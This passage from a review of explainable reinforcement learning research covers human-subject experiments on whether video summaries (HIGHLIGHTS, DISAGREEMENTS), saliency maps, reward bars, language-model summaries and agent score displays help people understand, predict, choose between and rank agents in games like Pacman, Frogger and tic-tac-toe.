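Knowledge of the task also has to be correct, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. In one well-known dataset of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" helps distinguish fake reviews from real ones. Crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people would say that the word is irrelevant and would distrust a model that relied on it. A reader who overrules the model because it highlights "Chicago" has understood the model but misjudged the task, much like the Pacman player who believes in survival.

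The researchers suggest including information about errors in the explanation, for example by stating how accurate the model is when "Chicago" is an important feature. For an agent, this would mean giving its average score next to the description of its strategy. If someone has already measured exactly what the user wants the agent to achieve, the score alone is enough to choose an agent. The explanation matters mainly for goals and situations that nobody has tested.

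In an experiment with 242 people, Chen and colleagues varied what participants could know about the task. Each participant used two facts about a person to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw a model's prediction and which fact influenced it more. For 136 participants, the facts were labelled as age and education. For the other 106, the researchers relabelled them "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of what participants could know about the facts. This group agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the first.

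That difference depends on how the researchers built the cases. They invented the model's predictions, half of which contradicted what most people would expect from someone's age and education. With fewer such cases, the informed group would have agreed more often. A narrower comparison, among 70 informed participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, is more convincing. When the model made the prediction they expected, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the explanation pointed to education and 84% if it pointed to age. The experiment shows that people judge explanations by what they already believe, but it doesn't show that this leads them to better decisions, because it measured agreement and not accuracy.

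### Describing an agent and predicting its next move

To judge how well a strategy will do, people first need a fairly good idea of what the agent will do. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how much a good description helps people predict this. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, and built a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies suffered damage.

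Participants first predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw its actual move, with the explanations for their group. One group saw saliency maps. Another saw reward bars, which split the agent's estimate of its future reward into six types $c$, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Each possible attack had its own set of bars, so people could see which gains and losses made the agent prefer one attack over another. A third group saw both kinds of explanation and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions for four basic concepts, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

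People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group, who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement, and people seem to have learned different things from each. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. Some of those 36 may simply have read the idea of a total score off the reward bars.

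Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions overall. Accuracy varied greatly between decision points, and no group improved during the session. At four points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group beat the 25% expected from random guessing.

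At three decision points, the people with both kinds of explanation made the worst predictions of any group, and the control group made the best. At one of these points, for example, a control participant correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, whether each object was a friend or an enemy, and how much health the enemies had, and predicted wrongly. The group with both explanations also had 17 timeouts, compared with 10 in the other three groups together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, calls the combined explanation "far from a panacea" because of the mental effort it required.

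A person who predicts single moves poorly may still choose the right agent, because mistakes about individual turns can cancel out over a game. Anderson and colleagues used only one agent, so their participants never had to choose. The experiment does show that a person can explain an agent's reasoning well and still be unable to apply that explanation to the situation at hand, which is a simpler task than estimating the result of a whole game.

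Reward bars are also an exception to the rule that explanations cover only the policy. They show the training reward the agent predicts for each action, so they contain some information about how the environment responds. But training reward may not be what the user wants, and the prediction can be wrong. In this experiment, the bars predicted heavy penalties for harming allies even when the agent was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned these estimates while it was still trying random moves, some of which hit friendly units, and it kept them after training, when the random moves had stopped. A user who took the bars as a forecast of results would have expected losses that had become unlikely. About half of the 124 participants saw the bars, and eight of them pointed out the problem.

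## Explanations that did help people choose an agent

Most of the explanations that have improved people's choices are short videos of agents at work, edited to show only the important moments. Reward bars and counterfactual images, by contrast, explain single decisions.

### How HIGHLIGHTS selects its clips

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm of Amir and Amir builds a summary while the agent plays. At every step it uses the agent's own Q-values to calculate how important the current state is:

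$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The gap between the best and the worst action is large when a wrong move would lose the agent many points. Suppose Pacman is in an empty corridor, and the agent expects 900 points if he goes left and 890 if he goes right. The importance of that state is 10. If a ghost is right behind him, and the agent expects 900 points from fleeing and 100 from turning round, the importance is 800.

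The summary holds a fixed number of clips, five in the experiments. Once it is full, the algorithm adds a new state only if it is more important than the least important state already there, which it replaces. Because a viewer learns little from a single frame, the algorithm saves a clip of 40 consecutive states, ten of which come after the important one. It also keeps a gap of 50 states between clips. The final summary is the five clips that remain after 50 games.

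One weakness is that the most important moments in a game can look alike, and a viewer learns little more from five narrow escapes from a ghost than from one. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state if the new one is more important. A near-duplicate can then replace only the scene it resembles, so a less dramatic but different scene can stay.

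Both versions rely on the agent's own estimates, so the algorithm will not select a dangerous moment if a poorly trained agent fails to recognise it. Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several agents to address this.

### Choosing between agents of different skill

To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants saw the agents in pairs, with the score hidden, and earned 10 cents each time they picked the better one to play on their behalf. Each participant made nine choices, judging all three pairs with each of the three kinds of summary.

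Amir and Amir's first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with randomly selected clips and with clips from the start of the first game, which is roughly what people see if they watch an agent until they run out of time. People chose the right agent most often with HIGHLIGHTS. Their odds of choosing correctly (the number of correct choices for each incorrect one) were 2.38 times those with random clips and 12.09 times those with the opening clips. For example, if people were right 60% of the time with random clips, they would be right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

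The opening clips misled participants most about the pair that should have been easiest to tell apart, the agents with 200 and 2,000 games of training. The better agent took more risks early, and participants judged it worse for this. One wrote that it had made "some risky turns which will end his play" before the other agent's. This resembles the belief that longer survival brings more points, since these participants saw the risks but not the points gained by taking them. The HIGHLIGHTS clips showed the same agent escaping ghosts, then luring and eating them, and participants often mentioned this when they explained their choices.

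The agents trained for 200 and 400 games were the hardest pair to compare, with scores only 470 points apart. (Huber and colleagues, summarizing the experiments in a 2021 article, called the 400 and 2,000 pair the hardest in the text but the 200 and 400 pair the hardest in a caption. The original scores support the caption.) In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only for the 400 and 2,000 pair. Amir and Amir think that the 200 and 2,000 pair was easy enough to judge from random clips and that the 200 and 400 pair was hard to judge with any summary.

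In the second experiment, with 48 participants, the odds of choosing correctly on the hardest pair were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.007), equivalent to going from 50% to 81% correct. The two versions did not differ significantly on the other pairs. Overall, participants were more likely to choose correctly with either version than with random clips, with odds ratios of 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS.

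Participants' comments suggest why. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest agent included a clip in which a ghost caught Pacman, and the summary of the 400-game agent showed it eating ghosts. People often cited these events, which happened to point to the right agent. But any agent gets caught sometimes, and with two agents so close in quality, another set of five clips might have shown the better one getting caught. Amir and Amir recognise this problem and propose that summaries also include how often each situation occurs.

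People were also poor judges of how much they had learned from a summary. When choosing between the 400 and 2,000 agents in the first experiment, they did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

### Better clips and saliency maps

In 2021, Huber and colleagues tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on agents based on neural networks. They measured both how well people understood the agents and how well they chose between them, which makes their experiment the most similar to the 2023 study in which counterfactuals raised understanding without improving choices. They divided 133 people into four groups. Two groups saw random clips and two saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlighting over the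 video.

The researchers had to change the formula for importance because the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. Their version of Pacman accepts nine joystick actions, some of which do the same thing. The agents almost never chose some of the nine, so they learned little about how bad those actions were. The new formula uses the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions.

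The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network. It starts with the Q-value of the action the agent chose and divides it among the neurons in the previous layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel $j$ has a relevance $R_j$, and the relevances add up to the original value:

$$\sum_j R_j = Q(s,a)$$

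The three agents had different reward functions: one used the ordinary game score, another rewarded only eating power pills, and the third used the game score but took away an extra 100 points whenever a ghost ate the agent. In the choice task, participants picked the agent they wanted to play for them from each of the three possible pairs, and the correct answer was the one that scored more points. In the understanding task, they chose up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining marks for right objects and losing marks for wrong ones. The table gives the average total for all three agents.

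| Clips | Saliency maps | Understanding score | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Without saliency maps, the better clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped with both tasks. Understanding scores rose from 1.50 to 2.50 (p = 0.008), and correct choices rose from 54% to 70% (p = 0.014). The effect sizes were similar. In random pairings of one person from each group, the person who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better on understanding in about 67% of pairs and on choices in about 65%. Understanding and choices improved together, as Hoffman and colleagues' model predicts.

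With saliency maps, better clips raised understanding from 0.73 to 2.55 (p = 0.00003), but correct choices rose only from 65% to 71% (p = 0.18). When a person who saw better clips was randomly paired with one who saw the other clips, the first did better on understanding in 79% of pairs and on choices in 57%.

With saliency maps added to random clips, correct choices rose from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062), while the understanding score fell by half. The p-value for understanding was 0.965 because the researchers tested only for an improvement. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.07 for understanding and 0.12 for choices. Neither change is well established, but if both are real, people can choose better while scoring worse on understanding.

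The experiment also can't show that saliency maps reduced the benefit of better clips. Better clips didn't clearly improve choices when saliency maps were present, but the published confidence intervals imply that the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of 21. Without saliency maps, the range is a gain of 3 to 28 points, which overlaps heavily with the first.

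Participants also wrote descriptions of each agent's strategy, which Huber and colleagues scored separately. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those who also had saliency maps wrote somewhat better descriptions (an average score of 2.13 versus 1.50, p = 0.088) but made almost the same number of correct choices. This may be because most of the improvement came from people noticing that the agent paid attention to the area around Pacman, which raised their scores but couldn't help them tell the agents apart, since it was true of all three.

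Few participants mentioned the saliency maps when they explained their choices, and some people misread them. In pilot studies, several people correctly noticed that an agent's attention was spread across the maze. They concluded that the agent must be good because it was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important.

Participants with AI training may have read the saliency maps better. Those who had taken an AI course or done AI research averaged 2.5 correct choices out of three with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and saliency maps, and 1.6 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV alone, but each group had only four or five such participants.

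### Showing where two agents disagree

Separate summaries of two agents can fail to show how the agents differ. Two competent agents may agree on which moments are most important and act the same way in all of them. If their summaries show different moments, the viewer can't see what the other agent would have done in each one. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) therefore developed DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that makes a single summary for a pair of agents.

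One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the algorithm checks what the second agent would do. When their choices differ, the second agent plays on from that point for a few steps while the algorithm records where it ends up. The algorithm then rewinds the second agent to the point of disagreement, and the second agent follows the leader again until they next disagree. The agents later swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

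Many disagreements have no consequences, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right. To find the ones that do, the algorithm compares the situations the agents reach $h$ steps after they split. It first puts both agents' Q-values on a common scale from 0 to 1, and takes each agent's value for a state to be its highest rescaled Q-value there. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the sum of the two agents' values. The importance of a disagreement is then

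$$I = \left| V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h}) \right|$$

where $s^{L}_{+h}$ is the state the leader reaches and $s^{D}_{+h}$ is the state the other agent reaches. The score is highest when one agent ends up somewhere both agents consider good and the other ends up somewhere both consider bad. The viewer sees both agents on the screen at once, starting from the same position. Part of the work of judging consequences is therefore already in the selection, although the judgement comes from the agents and could be wrong.

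Amitai and Amir tested this with Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. An expert agent averaged 110,000 points. An agent with a poorer view of approaching cars averaged 55,000, and one with half the expert's training averaged 50,000. The researchers randomly assigned 74 people to see either DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS summaries, and asked them to choose the better agent in each of the three pairs.

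People chose better with DISAGREEMENTS for every pair. The difference was very clear for the two pairs that included the expert (p < 0.001) and less clear for the two weaker agents (p = 0.018). It is a little uncertain which of those two weaker agents is better, because their average scores over just ten games each were only 5,000 points apart.

The expert scored twice as much as either of the other agents, a larger ratio than between any two of the 2018 Pacman agents, but people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips still struggled to identify it. Several thought it was indecisive, which the researchers trace to a single clip in which the frog hops back and forth between logs. Video clips of agents that differ in skill therefore don't guarantee good choices, even when the difference is large.

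In their second experiment, Amitai and Amir used three driving agents with different reward functions. One was rewarded for driving fast with a clear lane ahead, another for keeping its distance from all nearby cars, and the third for driving fast in the right-hand lane. The researchers showed 45 people both HIGHLIGHTS and DISAGREEMENTS summaries and asked which of two agents had more of a certain trait. The results of this test of understanding were mixed. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better for one question (p = 0.014), mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. DISAGREEMENTS did somewhat worse on another question (p = 0.187) because its clips showed the clear-lane agent speeding along an empty lane, which made it look as if the agent gave less weight to distance than it did.

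The researchers did not ask anyone to choose a driving agent. They point out that often no single self-driving car is best, because some people care more about safety and others about speed. A study that asked people to choose between such agents would have to give them a goal, as the 2023 Pacman experiment did. The evidence that DISAGREEMENTS improves choices comes only from Frogger, where everyone wanted the highest score.

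### Reward bars and written summaries

Two other kinds of explanation look promising for choosing an agent, but researchers have tested them only on related tasks. One is reward decomposition, which produced the reward bars that helped people describe an agent in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game. The agent picks the action whose bars have the highest total, so the bars show the quantities it uses to decide.

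*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two experiments that combined the reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, one with 127 people and a driving game, the other with 159 people and Pacman. Participants said which of two types of reward an agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent between them. Some groups saw video clips, while others saw one still image from each clip with the bars below it.

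The groups with still images and bars did better than the groups with video in both games (p < 0.02 for every comparison in the driving game and p < 0.001 in Pacman). HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random ones in Pacman (p = 0.002) but not in the driving game. The researchers acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. A participant could look for the tallest bar without working out anything about how the agent behaves.

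Even so, most participants got one question about the blue-ghost agent wrong. The agent valued blue ghosts slightly more than normal pills, but only about 30% of participants identified this with HIGHLIGHTS, whether they saw video or bars. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%.

The bars might help people choose an agent because they show what the agent expects to gain, but they would be hard to compare between agents. Training multiplied the blue-ghost agent's rewards for eating ghosts by 10 and its rewards for pills by 0.1. If the bars include these weights, a user who wants points couldn't tell from a tall blue-ghost bar whether the agent expects to eat many ghosts or gets a large reward for each one.

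The newer approach is to summarise an agent's strategy in writing. In *SySLLM* (2025), Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir did this with a language model. A program turned everything the agent saw and did in 50 games into text, and GPT-4 Turbo, a model much older than today's best, summarised it. The researchers generated ten summaries for each agent and used a measure of similarity in meaning to pick one that was neither too general nor too specific.

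They tested the summaries with 192 people and three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see far ahead and succeeded in 93% of games. Another could see only the nearby squares and succeeded in 77%, and the third moved at random and never succeeded. For understanding an agent, 75.5% of participants preferred the text to a HIGHLIGHTS video.

Participants then read a text summary or watched a video summary of an agent, and picked that agent from three short videos. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary. The text was much more popular, but the differences in performance between text and video were small and not significant for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). Recognising an agent is easier than choosing one, because a person can match a description to a video without judging whether the agent is any good.

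Text summaries have one advantage for choosing an agent: they could report results as well as behaviour, because the record given to the language model included the agent's rewards. According to its summary, the best agent usually finished in 15 to 25 steps with "near-maximal" rewards. The number of steps was accurate, but "near-maximal" seems generous for an agent that earned an average reward of 0.73 and failed 7% of the time. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the summaries against videos and found support for about 82% of the points, counting partial matches as half. A false statement about results would probably do more harm in a choice task than in a recognition task, where people could still identify the agent from other details.

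Summaries can also describe how several agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a small experiment that also tested understanding. Its 20 participants answered questions about coordination between agents more accurately with a new kind of summary than with flowchart-like diagrams of each agent, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for the summaries.

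### Why these explanations worked

The table sets the experiments that included a choice task beside the 2023 counterfactual experiment.

| Experiment | Difference between agents | Change in the explanation | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir | Amount of training | Better selection of video clips | Improved |
| Amitai and Amir | Amount of training, or vision | Clips of disagreements instead of separate summaries | Improved |
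| Huber and colleagues, 2021 | Reward function | Better selection of video clips | Improved without saliency maps, unclear with them |
| Huber and colleagues, 2021 | Reward function | Saliency maps added to clips | Unclear with random clips, almost none with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
| 2023 counterfactual experiment | Reward function | Counterfactuals added to still images | No improvement |

These explanations may have helped because the agents differed in skill and not in aim. If both agents pursue the user's goal, the user only has to see which one plays better. An agent that escapes ghosts and eats them is a better choice than one that gets caught, and the user can see this without working out how many points an extra minute of survival is worth. When the agents have different aims, the user has to work out which strategy earns more points.

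The 2021 experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Its agents had different reward functions, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV still improved choices from 54% to 70%. Those reward functions may have differed less than the ones in 2023, though, because the 2021 agent that feared ghosts still earned reward for scoring points, whereas its 2023 counterpart earned reward only for staying alive. The 2021 participants also had one goal throughout, instead of having to switch between points and survival.

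Another possibility is that people need moving clips, which can show the result of a decision when a still image can't, but the evidence for this is mixed. In its favor, participants in 2018 often mentioned ghosts that Pacman had eaten or that had caught him. However, people who saw random video clips without saliency maps in 2021 did little better than chance. The control group in 2023 saw only still images of HIGHLIGHTS states and chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 70% for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in 2021. This comparison is rough because the agents and questions were different, but it gives no sign that movement makes a large difference. The 2021 clips were also only about three seconds long, which is enough to show a capture but not how a strategy turns out over a game.

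A simpler account fits the table better. Choices improved when researchers showed people more informative situations, but did not clearly improve when they added an explanation of the agent's decisions to situations that were already well chosen. In 2021, 70% of choices were correct with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips alone and 71% with saliency maps added. In 2023, 65% were correct with HIGHLIGHTS states alone and 57% with the better counterfactuals added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two experiments therefore agree more than their main results suggest. The 2021 success came from replacing random clips with better ones, which the 2023 experiment did not try.

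On this account, people may not need to understand an agent's strategy to choose it. A viewer who sees an agent get caught can infer directly that it plays badly, without knowing whether it was after pills or ghosts. HIGHLIGHTS would work more like a well-chosen sample of the agent's performance than an explanation of its reasoning. This account would also explain how one unlucky clip made the Frogger expert look indecisive.

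The evidence for this is only suggestive. It comes from a few hundred online participants and two arcade games, and people compared only two agents at a time. The experiments also changed several things at once, so they don't separate the effects of skill, movement and the selection of situations.

A more decisive experiment would use one game and one set of choice questions. One group would compare agents that share an aim but differ in skill, and the other would compare equally well-trained agents with different aims. Half of each group would watch video clips, and the other half would see still images of the same moments. If aim is what matters, people should make worse choices between agents with different aims, even when they watch videos. If seeing results is what matters, the videos should help both groups.

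## Telling apart agents of similar quality

People struggle to choose between two agents that are almost equally good, even when both pursue the same goal. This happened with the Pacman agents trained for 200 and 400 games. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure how small a difference people can detect with the help of an explanation, and tries it out with ten people and six agents.

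### Explanation resolution and the ranking task

In microscopy, resolution is the shortest distance at which an observer can tell two points apart. By analogy, explanation resolution is the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets a person detect. Most people could probably tell a beginner from an expert after watching one game, without an explanation. Telling two experts apart may take a high-resolution explanation, and some agents may be too similar for any explanation to help.

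The research is aimed at people who must choose an agent before much performance data exists, such as someone buying a self-driving car or a developer who can't afford to test every model. It compares them to a sports coach who picks a team after a few practice sessions. These people may also need to know more than which agent is best, because the best one may be too expensive.

In the ranking task, a person therefore puts several agents in order from best to worst. If agent $i$ has true rank $r_i$ and the person gives it rank $\hat r_i$, the total error is

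$$L = \sum_i |\hat r_i - r_i|$$

A perfect ranking has an error of 0. With six agents, the reverse order has an error of 18, and random orders average $(6^2-1)/3 \approx 11.7$. A choice between two agents is either right or wrong, and a guess is right half the time, so a ranking gives more information per participant.

Dodge and colleagues measure an explanation's resolution by the average error of the people who used it. This doesn't quite match their definition, because the error also depends on the agents. The same explanation would look better when tested on a beginner, an average player and an expert than on three experts, so the measure is only useful for comparing explanations of the same agents. To find the smallest detectable difference, researchers would have to measure how often people order a pair of agents correctly as the gap in quality shrinks.

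### Making agents of graded quality

The researchers used an extended form of tic-tac-toe on a 9 by 4 board, in which the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. They trained a neural network through 125,000 games against a player that picked squares at random. For each of the 36 squares, the network estimates the probability of winning, losing or drawing, and the agent scores the square as

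$$v = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})$$

It then picks a square with a score at or near the maximum. The choice is partly random, so the same two agents can play many different games.

To get weaker agents, the researchers copied the network and damaged the copies. They chose one layer of a copy and added random noise to each of its weights $w$:

$$w' = w + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

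A small $\sigma$ barely changes how the agent plays, while a large one can make it play almost at random. The researchers made 24 damaged copies, one for each combination of six layers and four noise levels (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10). They called the copies mutants, after a software engineering method in which programmers insert small faults into a program to see whether their tests catch them. They kept five mutants of varying quality and added the undamaged original.

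The true order comes from a round-robin tournament in which every pair of agents played 1,000 games. The table numbers the agents by their tournament rank, and the last column shows how many of the ten participants ranked each agent correctly.

| Agent | Noise $\sigma$ | Damaged layer | Tournament wins (of 5,000) | Wins against a random player | Correct placements (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
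| 1 | None | None | 4,470 | 98.2% | 7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 503 | 48.0% | 7 |

Mutants take little compute to create because they need no further training. However, the researchers acknowledge that random noise may not resemble the systematic errors of real systems.

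### How well people ranked the agents

The ten participants each had two hours to rank the agents while thinking aloud. They decided which agents should play each other and stepped through the games move by move. After each game they filled in a short review form and rated both players from 1 to 5.

Below the board, participants could switch between three displays of an agent's own scores for the squares:

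- Scores Through-Time adds a column for each decision, with all 36 squares placed by score and the chosen square in colour.
- Scores On-the-Board gives each square its own small chart, arranged like the board, which shows how the score of that square changed during the game.
- Scores Best-to-Worst lines up the 36 scores for each decision from highest to lowest.

Two people ranked all six agents correctly, which someone guessing at random would do once in 720 attempts. The average total error was 3.8, compared with 11.7 for a random order. (Two group averages elsewhere in the paper imply 4.0, so one person's total is probably too low by two.) On average, participants put 2.9 agents in exactly the right place, compared with 1 by chance. Of the 31 wrong placements, 23 were off by a single rank.

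Agents 1 and 6 were the easiest to rank, and Agents 3 and 4 were the hardest. Some of this difference would appear in any ranking, because an agent at either end has a close rival on only one side. But Agents 3 and 4 were also evenly matched, with Agent 3 winning 526 of their 1,000 games. Someone would have to watch about 260 games between them to have an 80% chance of seeing Agent 3 win more often. They are easier to tell apart by their results against other agents. For example, Agent 3 beat Agent 2 in 33% of games, while Agent 4 beat it in only 6%.

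Participants rated the agents after each game, and these ratings, averaged over all ten people, followed the true order more closely than their final rankings did. The researchers suggest that collecting judgements along the way may be better. But averaging also cancels out individual mistakes, so this doesn't show that any one participant would have ranked the agents better from their own ratings.

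### Whether the displays helped

The study can't show whether the displays helped, because every participant had them. Participants also saw who won each game, and results alone are a good guide to which agent is better for anyone who watches enough games. In the tournament, the lower-ranked agent won only 16% of games.

How people spent their time suggests that they relied heavily on results. Four participants, including both who ranked perfectly, watched many games quickly and had an average error of 2. Five watched fewer games and studied each more closely, and their average error was 5.6. One of these five ranked Agent 1 third after seeing it play only once, in a loss to Agent 3. One of the perfect rankers watched 34 games, and saw Agent 1 lose to Agent 6 but also beat it in four other games. The difference in error could have other causes, because there were so few participants and they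 chose for themselves how to work.

The displays may still have helped with the closest pair. The other participant who ranked every agent correctly put Agent 3 above Agent 4 because Agent 3's decision-making in the graphs "made a lot of sense to me". A high-resolution explanation should make this kind of judgment possible, but a guess between two agents is also right half the time. The displays could also mislead people. Another participant first assumed that a steep slope in Scores Best-to-Worst meant a good agent, and dropped the idea only after seeing several more decisions.

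Dodge and colleagues calculated a resolution for the displays by grouping participants according to which ones they used most. The average error was 3.5 for the four people who mainly used Scores Through-Time and 6 for the one person who combined the other two displays. The researchers offer these figures only to demonstrate the calculation.

A larger experiment with the same game and displays did include people who saw no display. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, divided 86 people into eight groups, one for each combination of displays and one with none, and asked them at four points to predict an agent's next move. At those points, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people predicted correctly, with no significant differences between groups.

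The researchers then gave partial credit by counting how many places a predicted square fell below the agent's actual choice in the agent's ranking of the squares. The groups differed on the first prediction (p = 0.042), where people who had both Scores On-the-Board and Scores Best-to-Worst were off by an average of 15.4 places, compared with 10.6 for people with no display. Over all four predictions, the group without displays was off by 4.4 places and the other groups by between 3.9 and 5.9, so the displays did little for prediction. Koujalgi and colleagues also had participants rank and compare agents, which could show whether displays help people order them, but their paper reports only the predictions.

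### The best agent depends on the opponent

The tournament ranks the agents in one order, but other tests rank them differently. Agent 4 won more tournament games than Agent 5 (2,017 to 1,474) and won 592 of the 1,000 games between them. But Agent 5 beat the random player in 81.4% of games, while Agent 4 did so in only 73.0%, a difference too large to be due to luck over 1,000 games each. The table shows how often each of the three middle agents won against different opponents.

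| Opponent | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 16.3% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Agent 2 | 33.2% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Agent 3 | – | 47.4% | 8.7% |
| Agent 6 | 77.8% | 85.8% | 90.9% |
| Random player | 92.9% | 73.0% | 81.4% |
| Whole tournament | 54.2% | 40.3% | 29.5% |

A single number for each agent's skill cannot explain these results. The three agents' order against Agent 6 is the reverse of their order in the tournament. Agent 4 finished 543 wins ahead of Agent 5, and 387 of those extra wins came from games against Agent 3. Agent 6, the worst player overall, beat Agent 3 in 22.2% of games, more than twice as often as Agent 5 did.

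The tournament order also depends on which players enter. If the researchers had added seven random players, each playing 1,000 games against every agent, Agent 5 would have gained about 590 wins on Agent 4 and finished ahead of it, even though neither agent would have played any differently.

The best agent may therefore depend on the opponent. Here it doesn't if Agent 1 is available, because Agent 1 did at least as well as any other agent against every opponent. But a user who can only choose between Agent 4 and Agent 5 needs to consider the opponent, because Agent 5 is better against someone who plays almost at random, while Agent 4 is far better against an opponent like Agent 3.

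In the Pacman experiment, the right choice changed with the user's goal. Here the goal is always to win, but the environment changes (the $P$ in the formula for an agent's value). Users can't learn which opponents an agent will face by looking at its move scores. They may not even be able to tell how well it will do against a known opponent, because the scores are the agent's own estimates, made by a network that the researchers had damaged.

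Users may not care most about winning. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people who had worked with several agents preferred those that were more considerate of human actions to those that only maximised performance, so the highest-scoring agent would have been the wrong choice for many of them.

Dodge and colleagues asked participants to rank the agents from "best" to "worst" and scored the answers against the tournament results. Five of the ten participants placed Agent 5 too high, and only one placed it too low. Those five may have misjudged it or noticed how well it played against Agent 6. The total error counts both as the same mistake, but researchers could tell them apart by asking which agent is most likely to beat a particular opponent.

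## What knowledge of the task adds

Huber and colleagues attributed the result of their 2023 experiment to participants' lack of expertise in Pacman. If they are right, people who know a task well should be able to use explanations of agents to make better choices. Studies of such people only partly support this. Experienced StarCraft players overlooked events that they considered important, and explanations slowed skilled Minecraft players down.

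### Rules, payoffs and AI

"Expertise" covers at least three kinds of knowledge that someone choosing an agent might lack:

- Knowledge of the rules is knowing what can happen at each step, for example that a power pill turns the ghosts blue.
- Knowledge of payoffs is knowing which ways of playing lead to which results over a whole game, for example that chasing blue ghosts earns more points than keeping out of danger.
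- Knowledge of AI is knowing how agents learn and how to read explanations of them, for example that an agent may handle a situation badly if it rarely met it in training.

Everyone in the 2023 experiment had passed a quiz on the rules, so any knowledge they lacked must have been about payoffs or AI. Huber and colleagues had payoffs in mind, since their example was the belief that surviving longer earns more points. But a lack of AI knowledge could lead to the same poor choices. In the 2021 pilot studies, some people took widely spread attention as the sign of a good agent, and more time playing Pacman would not have helped them.

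People who don't know the payoffs need to see the results of different ways of playing, while people who don't know about AI need help understanding the explanation. Studies of experts rarely separate these two gaps, because people who have played a game for years know its rules and payoffs and have also formed their own habits.

### Experienced players watching StarCraft

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge et al., 2018) studied how people who knew this game, but not AI, would assess an agent. The researchers recruited 20 students with at least 10 hours of StarCraft experience and excluded anyone studying computer science. On average, participants had played 93 hours casually and 47 hours competitively.

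Participants worked in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing. Each pair watched a recording of a 16-minute game, which they could pause, rewind and explore, and wrote down every event they considered critical to the outcome. The researchers told them that one player was an AI, but both were human professionals, because the researchers couldn't find an agent that played well enough.

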